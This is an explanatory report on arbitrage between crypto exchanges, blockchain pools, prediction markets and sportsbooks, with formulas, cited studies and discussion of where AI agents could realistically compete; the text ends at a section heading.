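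Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, assume that arbitrageurs trade in the pool first and on the exchange second. The pool trade may not get into the block, and an arbitrageur who waits for confirmation before trading on the exchange has nothing to unwind if it fails. The exchange trade then has to be quick, and Wu and colleagues estimate that the leading firms make it between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the block. Before then, the exchange price can fall, and in a thinly traded coin the arbitrageur's own selling can push it down.

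The arbitrageur can also trade on both sides at once, as in *Second Thoughts*. This locks in the exchange price, but if the pool trade fails, the arbitrageur has sold coins without buying any. They can buy the coins back on the exchange, try the pool again in the next block, or wait a second and reconsider. The paper simulates a cautious trader whose pool trades succeed 35% of the time, using data from July to September 2025. This trader skips many gaps that look profitable. When the simulated blockchain confirmed trades every second instead of every 12, the trader made more than six times as many trades, with about three times the total volume. Some gaps stay open because confirmation is slow, even though bots have seen them. The one-second pool prices are estimates, since Ethereum doesn't yet confirm trades that quickly.

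### What the pool's depositors lose

The arbitrageur's gain comes from the people who deposited the coins and dollars. The algebra is short, and *Impermanent loss and loss-vs-rebalancing I* (2024) sets out a version of it. A constant-product pool with price *p* holds L/√p coins and L√p dollars, where L measures the size of the pool. Its total value is 2L√p. When the outside price moves from *p* to *p′*, an arbitrageur trades until the pool's price is also *p′*. If the pool charges no fee:

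Dollars paid in = L(√p′ − √p)

Value of coins taken out = p′ × L(1/√p − 1/√p′)

Depositors' loss = L(√p′ − √p)² / √p

Dividing the loss by the pool's value gives ½(√(p′/p) − 1)². For a small percentage move *r*, this is very close to r²/8.

In the example, the arbitrageur pays 2,470 dollars for 24.1 coins that are worth 2,530 outside the pool. The depositors lose about 61 dollars, or 0.03% of a pool worth 200,000. If the price then falls back to 100, arbitrageurs trade in the other direction and the depositors lose about 60 dollars more. The pool now holds what it held at the start, but someone who had sold the same 24.1 coins outside at 105 and bought them back at 100 would be about 120 dollars better off.

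In *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022), Milionis and colleagues use that person as their benchmark and call the shortfall loss versus rebalancing. Over a day of many small moves, the squared moves add up to the variance of the price, the square of its volatility, so the pool loses a fraction of its value equal to the variance divided by 8. At a daily volatility of 5%, that is 0.05² / 8, or about 0.03% of the pool a day and 11% over a year. The divisor is 8 because the pool is split evenly between the two assets. For a pool that keeps a share θ of its value in one of them, the rate is variance × θ(1 − θ)/2, according to *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026).

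In return, depositors earn a fee on every trade. In *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026) measured a pool of ether and a dollar-pegged coin on Uniswap, the best-known operator of such pools. In September 2025 the pool held 86 million dollars and handled about 6.4 million dollars of trades a day. At the standard 0.3% fee for this type of pool, depositors received about 19,300 dollars a day, or 0.022% of the pool.

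The formula gives a loss of 0.031% a day if volatility is 5%, and 0.017% if it is 3.7%, which is Ye and colleagues' estimate for ether over the following months. Depositors would be behind in the first case and slightly ahead in the second, and would break even near 4.2%. In practice, the break-even point is less exact because volatile days bring more arbitrage trades, which also pay fees.

Arbitrageurs keep much less than variance divided by 8, because the fee makes them ignore small gaps and takes part of their profit on large ones. The model of Ladóczki and colleagues estimates that arbitrageurs made 1,454 dollars a day from this pool, while the standard model, which assumes that prices move smoothly, gives 48 dollars. The standard estimate is lower because smooth prices seldom move far beyond the fee before the next block, whereas real prices jump. On 9 December 2024, for example, ether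 rose from 3,542 to 3,640 dollars in one second. A jump of that size would cost the depositors of an 86-million-dollar pool about 8,000 dollars before fees.

### Between two blockchains

When a coin's price differs between pools on two blockchains, the arbitrageur buys it on one and sells it on the other. The two trades can't share a block, so one can go through while the other fails. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* identified 242,535 completed arbitrages across nine blockchains between September 2023 and August 2024. In two-thirds of them, the trader already held the coins on both blockchains.

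The rest used a bridge. The median time between the two trades was 162 seconds with third-party bridges and 1,030 seconds with the blockchains' own bridges. Traders can't always choose the faster kind because some coins work with only one. The blockchains' own bridges are also practical in only one direction, since a transfer from a rollup (a cheaper blockchain that settles its records on Ethereum) back to Ethereum can take days.

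Whether to hold coins in advance depends on how often price gaps appear. In the paper's model, the cost of holding a coin, per unit traded, is its expected rate of decline divided by how often gaps appear. If a coin tends to lose 1% a week and gaps appear ten times a week, holding it costs 0.1% per trade. If a gap appears only once a week, holding it costs 1%, and using a bridge is probably better.

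To test how well rivals can learn an agent's pattern, Ye and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched the agent's last 20 trades and tried to predict the time and route of the next one. The attacker was right every time when the agent followed a fixed pattern, and 54% of the time when the agent moderately varied its timing, size and route.

Arbitrage costs are easy to underestimate. The finding that $10,000 trades between Arbitrum and Base would often be profitable assumes network and bridge costs of 70 cents. A pool fee of 0.01% on each side would add $2, more than the $1.30 the average gap is worth.

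### Who collects the money

| | Exchange to pool, on Ethereum | Between blockchains |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Wu and colleagues | *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* |
| Period | August 2023 to March 2025 | September 2023 to August 2024 |
| Trades | 7.2 million | 242,535 |
| Volume | $241.7 billion | $868.6 million |
| Revenue | $233.8 million | $10.05 million |
| Paid out of revenue | About $144 million to block builders | $1.4 million to networks, builders and bridges |
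| Concentration | 3 of 19 firms took 73% of revenue | 5 of 9,064 addresses made over half the trades |

The exchange-to-pool figures are estimates because the exchange part of each trade is private. Wu and colleagues assumed that each firm sold at the time that was usually most profitable for it and didn't move the price, so they treat their revenue estimate as an upper limit.

Block builders received about 61% of the revenue from exchange-to-pool arbitrage. The three largest arbitrage firms paid builders 71% of the revenue they earned, while the other sixteen paid 37%. The larger firms can afford this partly because the money often stays within the same business. SCP, the second-largest, operates as one business with the builder beaverbuild, and together they kept an estimated $78 million. Wintermute, the largest, has the same arrangement with the builder rsync. The third firm, which the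 researchers call Kayle, isn't known to own a builder but sent more than half its volume to one named Titan. Titan won more blocks on days when Kayle sent it more volume, and also on the day after.

Smaller firms, which specialised in less popular coins, often earned a higher return per trade than the leaders. Their trades were typically under 5,000 dollars and returned 0.2% to 1.2% before builder payments, while the leaders mostly earned less than 0.1%. Most of the smaller firms still disappeared, and researchers counted 23 major firms before October 2024 but only 11 by early 2025, when the top three were taking about 90% of the revenue.

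Arbitrage between blockchains earned a profit of about 1% of the amount traded, roughly ten times the revenue rate of trades between exchanges and pools, though this does not account for the risk of holding coins in several places. Arbitrageurs probably faced less competition between blockchains. When an Ethereum upgrade cut the cost of using rollups in March 2024, the profits did not spread more widely. The largest trader's average share of daily volume rose from 20% to 40%. That trader already had enough capital on Ethereum to take advantage of the extra opportunities.

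### What the search does to the network

Many rollups have no public queue of pending transactions, so arbitrage bots can't see a large trade coming and prepare for it. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, the bots instead send a continuous stream of transactions, each of which checks prices when it runs and trades only if it would make a profit.

Most arbitrage attempts end without a trade but still use the network's capacity. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found that in early 2025 the bots making these attempts accounted for 51% of the computing work on Base and 55% on Optimism, another rollup. Only 6% to 12% of the attempts led to a trade, and the bots paid less than a quarter of the fees, according to *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026).

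Wang and colleagues explain the volume by free entry. Bots add attempts until the average attempt earns only enough to cover its fee. If a block contains 10 cents of arbitrage profit and each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, about 100 attempts can break even. If the fee falls by a factor of ten, about 1,000 can. A network that adds capacity to lower fees for ordinary users therefore also attracts more bots.

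On Base, bot activity grew 184-fold between the March 2024 upgrade and June 2025, while all other activity grew 11.4-fold. Companies that run search tools for blockchain data, including Etherscan, ended free access to Base's data because of the cost of handling it. In June 2025 Base cut its capacity target from 70 to 50 million units of computing work. Over the next 30 days bot activity fell by 34% and other activity by 24%, so ordinary users bore much of the cut. Base later raised its minimum fee in steps, and bot activity fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026. Wang and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed to that fall.

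Paying more doesn't seem to help a bot win on the fastest rollups. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that more than 80% of failed transactions were attempted swaps, and about half of those swaps were in pools that trade ether against USDC, a dollar-pegged coin. Bots rarely paid extra for a better position. On Arbitrum and ZKsync, the failures clustered at the very start of each block, which is consistent with bots competing on speed.

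AI agents may add little to this congestion on busy networks. In the free-entry model, the number of attempts depends on the available profit and the fee, so a thousand new bots would mostly displace existing ones. New bots would make more difference on a new blockchain that few bots have reached.

### Which races a slower agent can enter

Language models are too slow to compete directly for price gaps in the major coins, but an agent can write a fast bot to do it. In *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents wrote and repaired bots that profit from the order of blockchain transactions, but the agents made no live decisions. The finished bots planned a trade in well under a second, and adapting them to other pools and blockchains cost less than 60 dollars in model fees. However, *EVAGE* tested the bots on past blocks, with no competitors and unlimited capital. To compete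 for real gaps between an exchange and a pool, a bot's owner would also need low exchange fees and a builder willing to include the trades. Most of the smaller specialists failed even with fast software.

Anyone who can write a bot can probe for price gaps on rollups, but free entry leaves little profit for a newcomer without some advantage. Prospects are somewhat better between blockchains. Outside the busiest pairs, about one in five of the trades in *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* took more than ten minutes, long enough for a model to take part. An agent could also learn which route to choose. In 180 simulated days, Ye and colleagues found that an agent that learned which routes worked earned 2,627 dollars on average, while one that chose at random lost 135. But the learning agent beat the simple rule of taking the route with the biggest apparent profit in only 57 of 100 runs. The simulation also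 gave each route a fixed success rate, which makes learning easier than in a market where rivals adapt.

New coins give arbitrageurs more time. When the coin OMNI launched in December 2023, arbitrage between blockchains surged for six days and collapsed once a centralised exchange listed it. An agent that could read the launch announcement and connect to the new pools within an hour would have had nearly six days to trade. However, thinly traded coins are easy to manipulate.

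Price premiums in particular countries and discounts on distrusted exchanges can last long enough for even the slowest model to react. An agent can monitor hundreds of venues at little cost, but it can't open a foreign bank account, raise a legal transfer limit or make a failing exchange pay out. Its owner would need to have that access already, or accept the risk that the exchange won't pay.

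## Why do prediction markets still disagree on price?

Two prediction markets can quote different prices for the same event for weeks, even when people trade heavily on both. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared more than 100,000 events on ten venues up to August 2025. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically linked contract on another venue. Among the most heavily traded of these, prices were typically 2% to 4% away from the level that arbitrage should enforce, even after accounting for trading costs.

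Price gaps between crypto exchanges have mostly shrunk to a few hundredths of a percent, partly because a bitcoin is the same on every exchange and an arbitrageur can sell it immediately. Prediction markets, however, each write their own rules for deciding whether an event happened, and an arbitrageur who holds opposite contracts on two of them usually has to wait for the outcome to collect.

### The sums that prices should obey

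A YES contract pays one dollar if the event happens, and a NO contract pays one dollar if it doesn't, so one of each always pays a dollar in total. If an event has *n* possible outcomes and exactly one of them can occur, then exactly one YES contract pays and all the NO contracts except one pay:

YES + NO = 1

All the YES contracts together = 1

All the NO contracts together = n − 1

These sums describe payouts at settlement, but prices can depart from them before then. *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions* gives an example with three election outcomes whose YES contracts cost 45, 40 and 20 cents, or $1.05 in total. The matching NO contracts should cost about 55, 60 and 80 cents. A trader who buys all three NO contracts pays $1.95, receives $2.00 at settlement and gains 5 cents. If the YES contracts cost 95 cents in total, the trader would instead buy one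 of each YES contract and also gain 5 cents.

The second and third sums hold only if the list of outcomes is complete and exactly one can win. The organisers of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship named two winners, but Polymarket's framework allowed only one outcome to be true.

The first sum rarely fails within a single venue, because on most venues one pricing mechanism covers both sides. On Polymarket, an order to buy YES at 46 cents is also an order to sell NO at 54. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, rebuilt the two order books from 308 million messages over a week in May 2026 and found that they mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated glitches in the data feed. Chepkova described leaderboard wallets that bought both sides of a contract for less than a dollar. They probably bought the two sides at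 different moments, or posted offers and waited for others to accept them. Either way, they risked the price moving before they held both.

### One trade across two venues

In the earlier example, YES costs 46 cents on venue A and NO on the same event costs 50 cents on venue B. The pair costs 96 cents and pays a dollar. If each venue charges one cent per contract, the cost rises to 98 cents and the gain falls from 4 cents to 2, which is 2.04% of the money spent.

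The way a venue charges fees matters as much as the amount. Suppose both venues instead take 10% of the profit on a winning contract. The winning contract earns either 54 or 50 cents, so the fee is 5.4 or 5.0 cents. That is more than the whole gain, because neither venue deducts the loss on the other contract. In *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, Stershic and Gujral found large potential arbitrage profits on the American venue PredictIt in the 2016 election and smaller ones in 2020. PredictIt's prices were chronically out of line compared with those on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an older academic venue. The paper discusses PredictIt's profit fees and its limits on how many contracts a trader can hold as causes.

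If the event is 60 days away, the trader could repeat the trade about 6.1 times a year, so 2.04% becomes a simple annual return of 12.4%, compared with 25.3% without fees. The same 2 cents would return 106% a year if the event were a week away, but only 2% if it were a year away, which is less than a 4% bank deposit would pay. These annual figures assume that the trader finds another equally good trade on the day each one settles.

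Waiting costs can't fully explain the price gaps. Good Authority's *the perils of election prediction markets* quotes a study of more than 2,500 political contracts on four venues during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Prices of identical contracts diverged, and arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when capital had the shortest time to wait. News may have reached traders on different venues at different speeds. Arbitrageurs may also have already committed their money to earlier gaps, as Shleifer and Vishny's argument would predict.

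### When the two contracts settle differently

The trade is riskless only if both venues reach the same verdict.

| Venue A's verdict | Venue B's verdict | YES on A plus NO on B pays | Gain on 98 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1.00 | +$0.02 |
| No | No | $1.00 | +$0.02 |
| Yes | No | $2.00 | +$1.02 |
| No | Yes | $0.00 | −$0.98 |

If the two kinds of mismatch were equally likely, they would cancel out on average, though the trader would take on a lot of risk for 2 cents. But a price gap often suggests that they aren't equally likely. YES may be cheaper on A because A's rules are stricter, so B sometimes pays when A doesn't. If the chance of that is 4%, YES is worth 46 cents on A and 50 cents on B, both prices are right, and the trader loses 2 cents on average after fees.

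Gebele and Matthes use the 2024 US presidential election to show that similar contracts are not always equivalent. Their reference contract is "Donald Trump elected as next president in 2024". They class "Donald Trump wins 2024 U.S. presidential election" as equivalent, because it pays out in the same circumstances. A contract on Trump receiving at least 300 Electoral College votes is narrower, because 270 are enough to win. A contract on the Democrats winning the Senate is logically independent, even though its price probably moves with the others.

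An arbitrageur can still use the narrower contract by buying the right side of each one. YES on Trump's election and NO on his winning 300 or more electoral votes together pay at least a dollar, and two dollars if he wins with 270 to 299. The opposite pair pays nothing in that case. Trump won 312 votes, so both pairs would have paid a dollar, and a trader who had confused the two contracts would have had no reason to notice the mistake.

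Contracts with the same title can also settle at different times. One venue might pay when news organisations call the presidential race, while another pays when the winner takes office about eleven weeks later. An arbitrageur's money stays locked up on the second venue until then, and the two contracts would settle differently if the winner died before taking office.

Other differences are easier to miss. Kalshi and Polymarket both offer contracts on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often record different temperatures. Gebele and Matthes's matching software and the person who checked its matches both treated these contracts as equivalent.

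Venues also handle disputes differently. On Polymarket, a proposed result stands unless someone challenges it. If the challenge goes far enough, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome, and a few large holders have much of the voting power. Disputed events account for about $972 million of trading, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*. A vote by UMA holders doesn't bind Kalshi, so even contracts with identical rules can pay out differently.

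### Forty million dollars or one million

Two estimates of arbitrageurs' profits on Polymarket differ by a factor of about 36. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated $40 million in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, while Gebele and colleagues estimated $1.12 million.

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Markets that resolved from April 2024 to April 2025 | Events up to the end of 2025, plus 51 from Polymarket's early years |
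| YES and NO on the same contract | Included, $10.6 million | Excluded |
| Sets of exclusive outcomes | $29 million | $1.12 million |
| Time allowed between purchases | About half an hour | 10 seconds before a conversion, or 10 minutes for a full set |
| Sets with an unlikely outcome missing | Included | Excluded |

Gebele and colleagues applied their criteria to the same twelve months and found $291,424, about 1% of the $29 million on the comparable row, so the difference isn't due to the periods studied.

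Most of the difference comes from how studies define arbitrage. Suppose a trader buys YES at 46 cents, the price rises, and twenty minutes later the trader buys NO at 50. The records show a pair that cost 96 cents, which looks like arbitrage if the study allows half an hour between purchases. But for those twenty minutes the trader held an ordinary bet and would have lost money if the price had fallen. Leaving out unlikely outcomes can also make a bet look like arbitrage. A trader who holds YES on every candidate except a 1% outsider has a very good bet, but will lose everything if the outsider wins.

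The stricter criteria exclude some real arbitrage, such as when a trader builds a full set over an hour. Gebele and colleagues also left out 75 conversions that three addresses made within seven minutes in December 2025, for an estimated profit of 381,748 dollars, because they judged that these looked more like coordinated transfers than competition. Including them would raise the total by a third. The smaller estimate is still the better measure of riskless profit, while the 40 million is closer to what traders made from buying offsetting contracts in general, some of it by taking risk.

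### The tool that frees capital early

About 97% of the smaller total came from trades that used a single tool, Polymarket's NegRisk Adapter. It works because of another payoff identity. With three exclusive outcomes A, B and C:

NO on A + NO on B = 1 dollar + YES on C

If C wins, both NO contracts pay and each side is worth two dollars. If A or B wins, each side is worth one dollar. Since the two sides always pay the same, the adapter lets a trader exchange the left side for the right side immediately.

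In the example with prices of 45, 40 and 20 cents, the trader buys NO on the first two outcomes for 55 and 60 cents, a total of 1.15 dollars. The adapter returns a dollar and a YES contract on the third outcome, which the trader sells for 20 cents. The gain is 5 cents, the same as from buying all three NO contracts and waiting for settlement, but the trader gets the money back in seconds. Finding one such gap a day for 60 days would earn 3 dollars on the same 1.15 dollars, while waiting 60 days for settlement would earn 5 cents on 1.95 dollars.

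The adapter works in only one direction. When the YES contracts are too cheap, adding up to 95 cents for example, a trader has to buy them all and wait for the market to resolve. In order books from sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 gaps where the adapter could not help and only 36 where it could. In Polymarket's early years, before the adapter existed, the two kinds of gap were about equally common. This change is what one would expect if the adapter had closed the gaps it can help with, but the periods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that it did.

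Of the 624 gaps the study followed, 366 lasted more than 50 minutes, the longest it could measure in an hour-long sample. Most of the rest closed within seconds, with a median of about 16 seconds on the side the adapter doesn't cover. An agent that consults its model every few minutes could catch only the long-lasting gaps, most of which require it to lock up its money.

Ten addresses made about 75% of the adapter profits. The median profit per conversion fell from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and to 8 cents by early 2026. Growing competition is a likely cause, though the mix of markets also changed.

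Venues could reduce the wait further. Gebele and colleagues built a working prototype of an adapter for the reverse direction. It needs a final list of the outcomes that can win, because Polymarket events often include blank placeholders for candidates who may be added later. A NO contract on a placeholder that is never filled is certain to pay a dollar, so an adapter that handed out such contracts would create money from nothing. Kalshi instead releases the part of a trader's deposit that isn't needed when positions are mutually exclusive. Neither method works across venues. Kalshi cannot recognise that a Polymarket contract offsets one of its own, so the money in both halves of a cross-venue trade stays locked up until the markets resolve.

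### Contracts that logic connects

Prices on different but related questions can also be inconsistent. Suppose YES on Trump winning the election costs 52 cents, while YES on him winning at least 300 electoral votes costs 55. Winning 300 electoral votes means winning the election, so the second contract can't be worth more than the first. A trader who buys YES on the election for 52 cents and NO on the 300 votes for 45 spends 97 cents and gets back at least a dollar.

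*Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (Shi et al., 2026) gives a general test for such contradictions. The test starts with a list of every combination of payouts that can occur. In the example there are three: both contracts pay, only the election contract pays, or neither does. Assigning a probability to each combination produces a pair of fair prices, and the set of all pairs that can be produced this way is called the convex hull. If the actual prices lie outside it, no probabilities can justify them, and Shi and colleagues prove that an arbitrage must exist. Integer programming, which optimises over choices that come in whole units, then finds the best combination of contracts to buy.

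The hard part is knowing which combinations of outcomes can occur. Shi and colleagues used the venues' data and analyzed the meaning of the settlement rules to identify 1.9 million logical relations and build constraints on more than 255,000 contracts. No team of people could read that many rules, and comparing every pair of contracts would take even more work, since 255,000 contracts form more than 32 billion pairs.

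Language models have only recently become good enough for this work. Saguillo and colleagues gave a small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections. After an automatic consistency check, 374 pairs remained as candidates for arbitrage, but only 13 passed a manual check. The model had confused the popular vote with the electoral vote, and the winner of a swing state with the winner of the presidency. Traders had also exploited only four of the 11 linked pairs that *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions* examined, for about 95,000 dollars in total.

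Gebele and Matthes got much better results by narrowing the search first. Their software compared only contracts in the same category with overlapping dates, picked the 20 most similar texts for each, and had a language model compare the settlement rules in two passes. The false-positive rate was below 2% in a human-labelled sample. Among the contracts judged equivalent that had already settled, only the New York temperature contracts settled differently. The matching used about 200 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would cost 200 dollars at one dollar per million.

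Reading the contracts can also help traders who rely on statistics. *LLM as a Risk Manager* studied pairs of Kalshi contracts on economic news in which one price seemed to follow the other, and used a language model to remove pairs with no sensible connection. The win rate rose only from 51.4% to 54.5%, but the average loss per losing trade fell from $649 to $347.

Letting the same model set the prices would be a mistake, however. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related stock market events and calculated how much a bettor could be guaranteed to win by betting against the answers. The guaranteed winnings grew when the questions linked two shares instead of one. An agent is better off using the model to work out which outcomes exclude each other and ordinary code to do the arithmetic.

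### Would 3.5% a week survive real trading?

Shi and colleagues replayed Polymarket's full order books and simulated an arbitrageur who bought these portfolios at the displayed offers. On the portfolios that had settled, the arbitrageur earned a riskless 3.5% a week after spreads and fees. If reinvested at that rate, $10,000 would grow to almost $60,000 in a year. By comparison, the 60-day trade between two venues earns about 0.24% a week.

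The simulated trader is idealized because it takes everything on offer at every opportunity and reuses the money as soon as a contract settles. Real traders have to compete for offers. If five equally fast bots chase the same ones, each gets about a fifth of them and four-fifths of its money may sit idle, so the weekly return on its whole account would be closer to 0.7%.

Failed trades would cut the return further. Suppose a successful trade gains 3 cents, but one attempt in four leaves the trader with half a position, which must be sold at a 5-cent loss. The average gain per attempt falls to 1 cent.

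Counting only settled portfolios probably also improves the result, because it excludes contracts that are months from settlement, which hold capital longest. An arbitrageur who could use only fast-settling contracts might run out of them.

Simulations can also count the same offer more than once. Someone's offer to sell 50 contracts might fit into a dozen different portfolios, and a gap that lasts a minute can appear in hundreds of snapshots. For this reason, *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) allowed only one trade per gap, and found just seven usable gaps during games across 3,042 basketball markets. *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* (Yang, 2026) reports that gaps in single basketball markets closed in a median of 3.6 seconds, and that linked markets had too little on offer for traders to earn much.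 Basketball probably attracts more bots than most subjects, so gaps may be more common in other markets.

However, Rothschild and Pennock (2014) placed several thousand dollars of real orders on prediction markets in a randomised trial and found that far more was available near the quoted price than the order book showed. Some traders evidently kept offers in reserve, so the arbitrage opportunities were significantly larger than an observer would have estimated. That was more than a decade ago, and today's market-making bots may withdraw after a large trade instead of replenishing their offers.

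A small account that reached contracts nobody else was checking might earn something like the simulated return for a while, but that return is unlikely to hold for many accounts or much capital. Even the adapter profits that Gebele and colleagues measured across the whole venue came to only about 1.1 million dollars over roughly two years.

### What cheap reading changes

Shi and colleagues also found that gaps lasted longer and fewer traders took part where the logical relations were harder to discover and the trades harder to carry out, as Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts. If an agent can read a contract's rules for a fraction of a cent, discovering these relations costs almost nothing. Contradictions between obscure contracts on the same venue should then shrink, starting with contracts that settle soon. These profits may disappear quickly for small traders, as they did with conversions.

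*The Extent of Price Misalignment* (2012), an early draft of Rothschild and Pennock's paper, proposed that the exchange should find and fix logical contradictions so that traders could concentrate on supplying information. That was a large technical project at the time, but a venue could now have an AI model check each new contract against all the existing ones before listing it, and warn users when two sets of rules differ. Ordinary traders would get better prices, and arbitrageurs would lose the income.

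AI agents that read contract rules at low cost do much less to close price gaps between venues. They can keep a trader from mistakenly pairing the Central Park and LaGuardia contracts, which might leave open some gaps that careless traders used to close. But they can't get a trader's deposit back from Kalshi when the trader holds the opposite contract on Polymarket, predict how UMA holders will vote, or give anyone legal access to both venues. A 2-cent gap on an election a year away will still pay less than a bank deposit, even if many agents notice it.

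## Can agents arbitrage sports betting?

Software can easily find price gaps between bookmakers, but collecting the profit is harder than on a crypto exchange or a prediction market. A bookmaker takes the other side of every bet, so a customer who keeps winning costs it money. In Britain and the United States, it can usually limit the customer's bets or close the account.

### Odds, margin and the sure bet

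Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns per dollar staked, including the stake, so a winning $10 bet at odds of 2.10 returns $21. Odds are fair when they equal 1 divided by the probability of the outcome, so an outcome with a 50% chance has fair odds of 2.00. Bookmakers normally offer less. If one offers 1.90 on each side of an even match, the inverses of the two odds add up to 1.053, and the 5.3% above 1 is the bookmaker's margin. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives about the same margin for English Premier League matches.

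A bettor who backs every outcome with one bookmaker loses the margin. Taking each outcome from whichever bookmaker pays the most for it can do better. The profit is certain when the inverses of the best odds for all *n* outcomes add up to less than 1:

1/o₁ + 1/o₂ + … + 1/oₙ < 1

Suppose bookmaker A offers 2.10 on one tennis player and bookmaker B offers 2.05 on the other. The inverses of these odds are 0.476 and 0.488, which add up to 0.964. A bettor with $100 splits it in proportion to the inverses so that the payout is the same whoever wins, staking $49.40 on the first player and $50.60 on the second. The bettor gets back about $103.74 within hours, a gain of 3.74%.

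A sure bet can exist even when each bookmaker charges its usual margin. If A offers 2.10 and 1.75 on the two players while B offers 1.78 and 2.05, both margins are about 5%. With the margins removed, A's odds imply that the first player has a 45.5% chance and B's imply 53.5%. When two bookmakers charge the same margin *m*, a sure bet requires their implied probabilities to differ by more than m/(1 + m), which is 4.8 percentage points for a 5% margin.

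According to *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017), a bookmaker might offer unusually generous odds to attract customers, or to draw more bets on one side after taking too many on the other.

### When one of the two bets fails

As in crypto arbitrage, either of the two trades can fail. The table shows the bettor's profit on the same $100 trade.

| What happens | First player wins | Second player wins |
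|---|---|---|
| Both bets stand | +$3.74 | +$3.74 |
| B cuts its odds to 1.85, and the bettor stakes more to cover the first bet | −$1.74 | −$1.74 |
| B accepts only $10.45 of the second bet | +$43.89 | −$38.43 |
| A cancels the first bet and refunds it | −$50.60 | +$53.13 |

Odds often change quickly. In about 30% of cases, the bookmaker had already changed an attractive price by the time the software that Kaunitz and colleagues built displayed it. An agent could check both prices just before betting, but during a match many bookmakers hold a bet for a few seconds before accepting it.

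The bookmaker Betway actually set the $10.45 limit when Kaunitz and colleagues tried to bet $50. A bettor who knew about the limit beforehand could shrink the first bet to match, but the whole trade would then earn 77 cents.

Bookmakers' terms commonly let them cancel a bet taken at an obviously mistaken price. This matters more to arbitrageurs than to other customers, because a price that creates a sure bet is more likely than most to be a mistake. If A cancels its bet because 2.10 was an error, the bettor is left with only the bet at B. If B's odds were about right, the second player wins 46.5% of the time, and that bet loses about $2.40 on average.

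### How bookmakers limit winners

Kaunitz and colleagues bet real money to test whether bookmakers would let a winning customer keep betting. Their software averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers, converted the average into a probability, and subtracted five percentage points to allow for the margin. It then flagged any bookmaker whose odds were higher than this adjusted probability implied. If the average odds were 2.00, a bookmaker would have to offer more than 1/(0.50 − 0.05), or 2.22. The researchers bet on the flagged outcome without covering the others, so any single bet could lose. This strategy, called value betting, depends on the same out-of-line prices as arbitrage.

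The rule would have returned 3.5% over 56,435 bets when applied to the final odds of 479,440 football matches from 2005 to 2015. In 2016 the researchers spent five months betting their own money and made $957.50 on 265 bets of $50. That is 7.2% of the amount staked if every bet was for the full $50, although the paper gives 8.5%. The sample is small, and when they combined it with an earlier trial without money, random betting had about a 1 in 11 chance of doing as well.

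Within months, several bookmakers had cut the stakes they would accept, one to $1.25, and the researchers stopped. Another bookmaker closed its website while holding 90 euros of their money. A person placed all the bets by hand and missed many that the software flagged. In a simulation over a similar period, the rule would have led to roughly ten times as many bets. An agent working day and night could have placed most of those, but the bookmakers would presumably have noticed it sooner.

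Britain's Gambling Commission has since measured how common these limits are, using data on 14.9 million online accounts that placed at least one bet in 2024. Its chief executive reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025) that bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of these accounts, or 4.31%, and closed 2.23% for commercial reasons. The most common restriction is a cut in the maximum stake, and more than half of these cuts left the customer with less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

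A staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) gives a much lower figure. On 10 December 2024, bookmakers were limiting 0.64% of accounts in the state, and about 70% of those could bet less than a quarter of the default maximum. The British and Massachusetts figures aren't directly comparable, because the British one includes closed accounts and covers a year or more, while the Massachusetts one covers a single day.

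These averages probably understate the risk to an arbitrageur, since most customers lose and give the bookmaker little reason to restrict them. In a British survey of almost 10,000 keen bettors, 31.9% reported a restriction in the past 12 months, up from 25.6% in 2023, according to Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*. In the official British data, 46.78% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all accounts. Bookmakers therefore restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of losing ones.

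Bookmakers left most profitable accounts alone, and about half of the accounts they restricted were losing, so profit alone can't be the trigger. The Massachusetts memo points to a better predictor, which is whether a customer regularly gets better odds than the final odds before the match. Arbitrageurs do this almost automatically, because they pick prices that are out of line with the market and likely to move back. They can do so even on an account that is losing money, when the winning halves of their trades happen to be with other bookmakers. Once limited, most customers in the Massachusetts data kept the same limit over the next six months, even if their betting had changed substantially.

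The law gives winners little protection. Rhodes notes that being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic under British discrimination law. Spain, however, recognises a right to bet, according to the regulatory news service Vixio. Massachusetts became the first American state to regulate how bookmakers limit customers, with a rule that takes effect on 1 June 2026 unless bookmakers obtain waivers. Edelstein (2026) reports that the rule requires bookmakers to notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them, though bookmakers can still impose limits.

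### Exchanges and prediction markets

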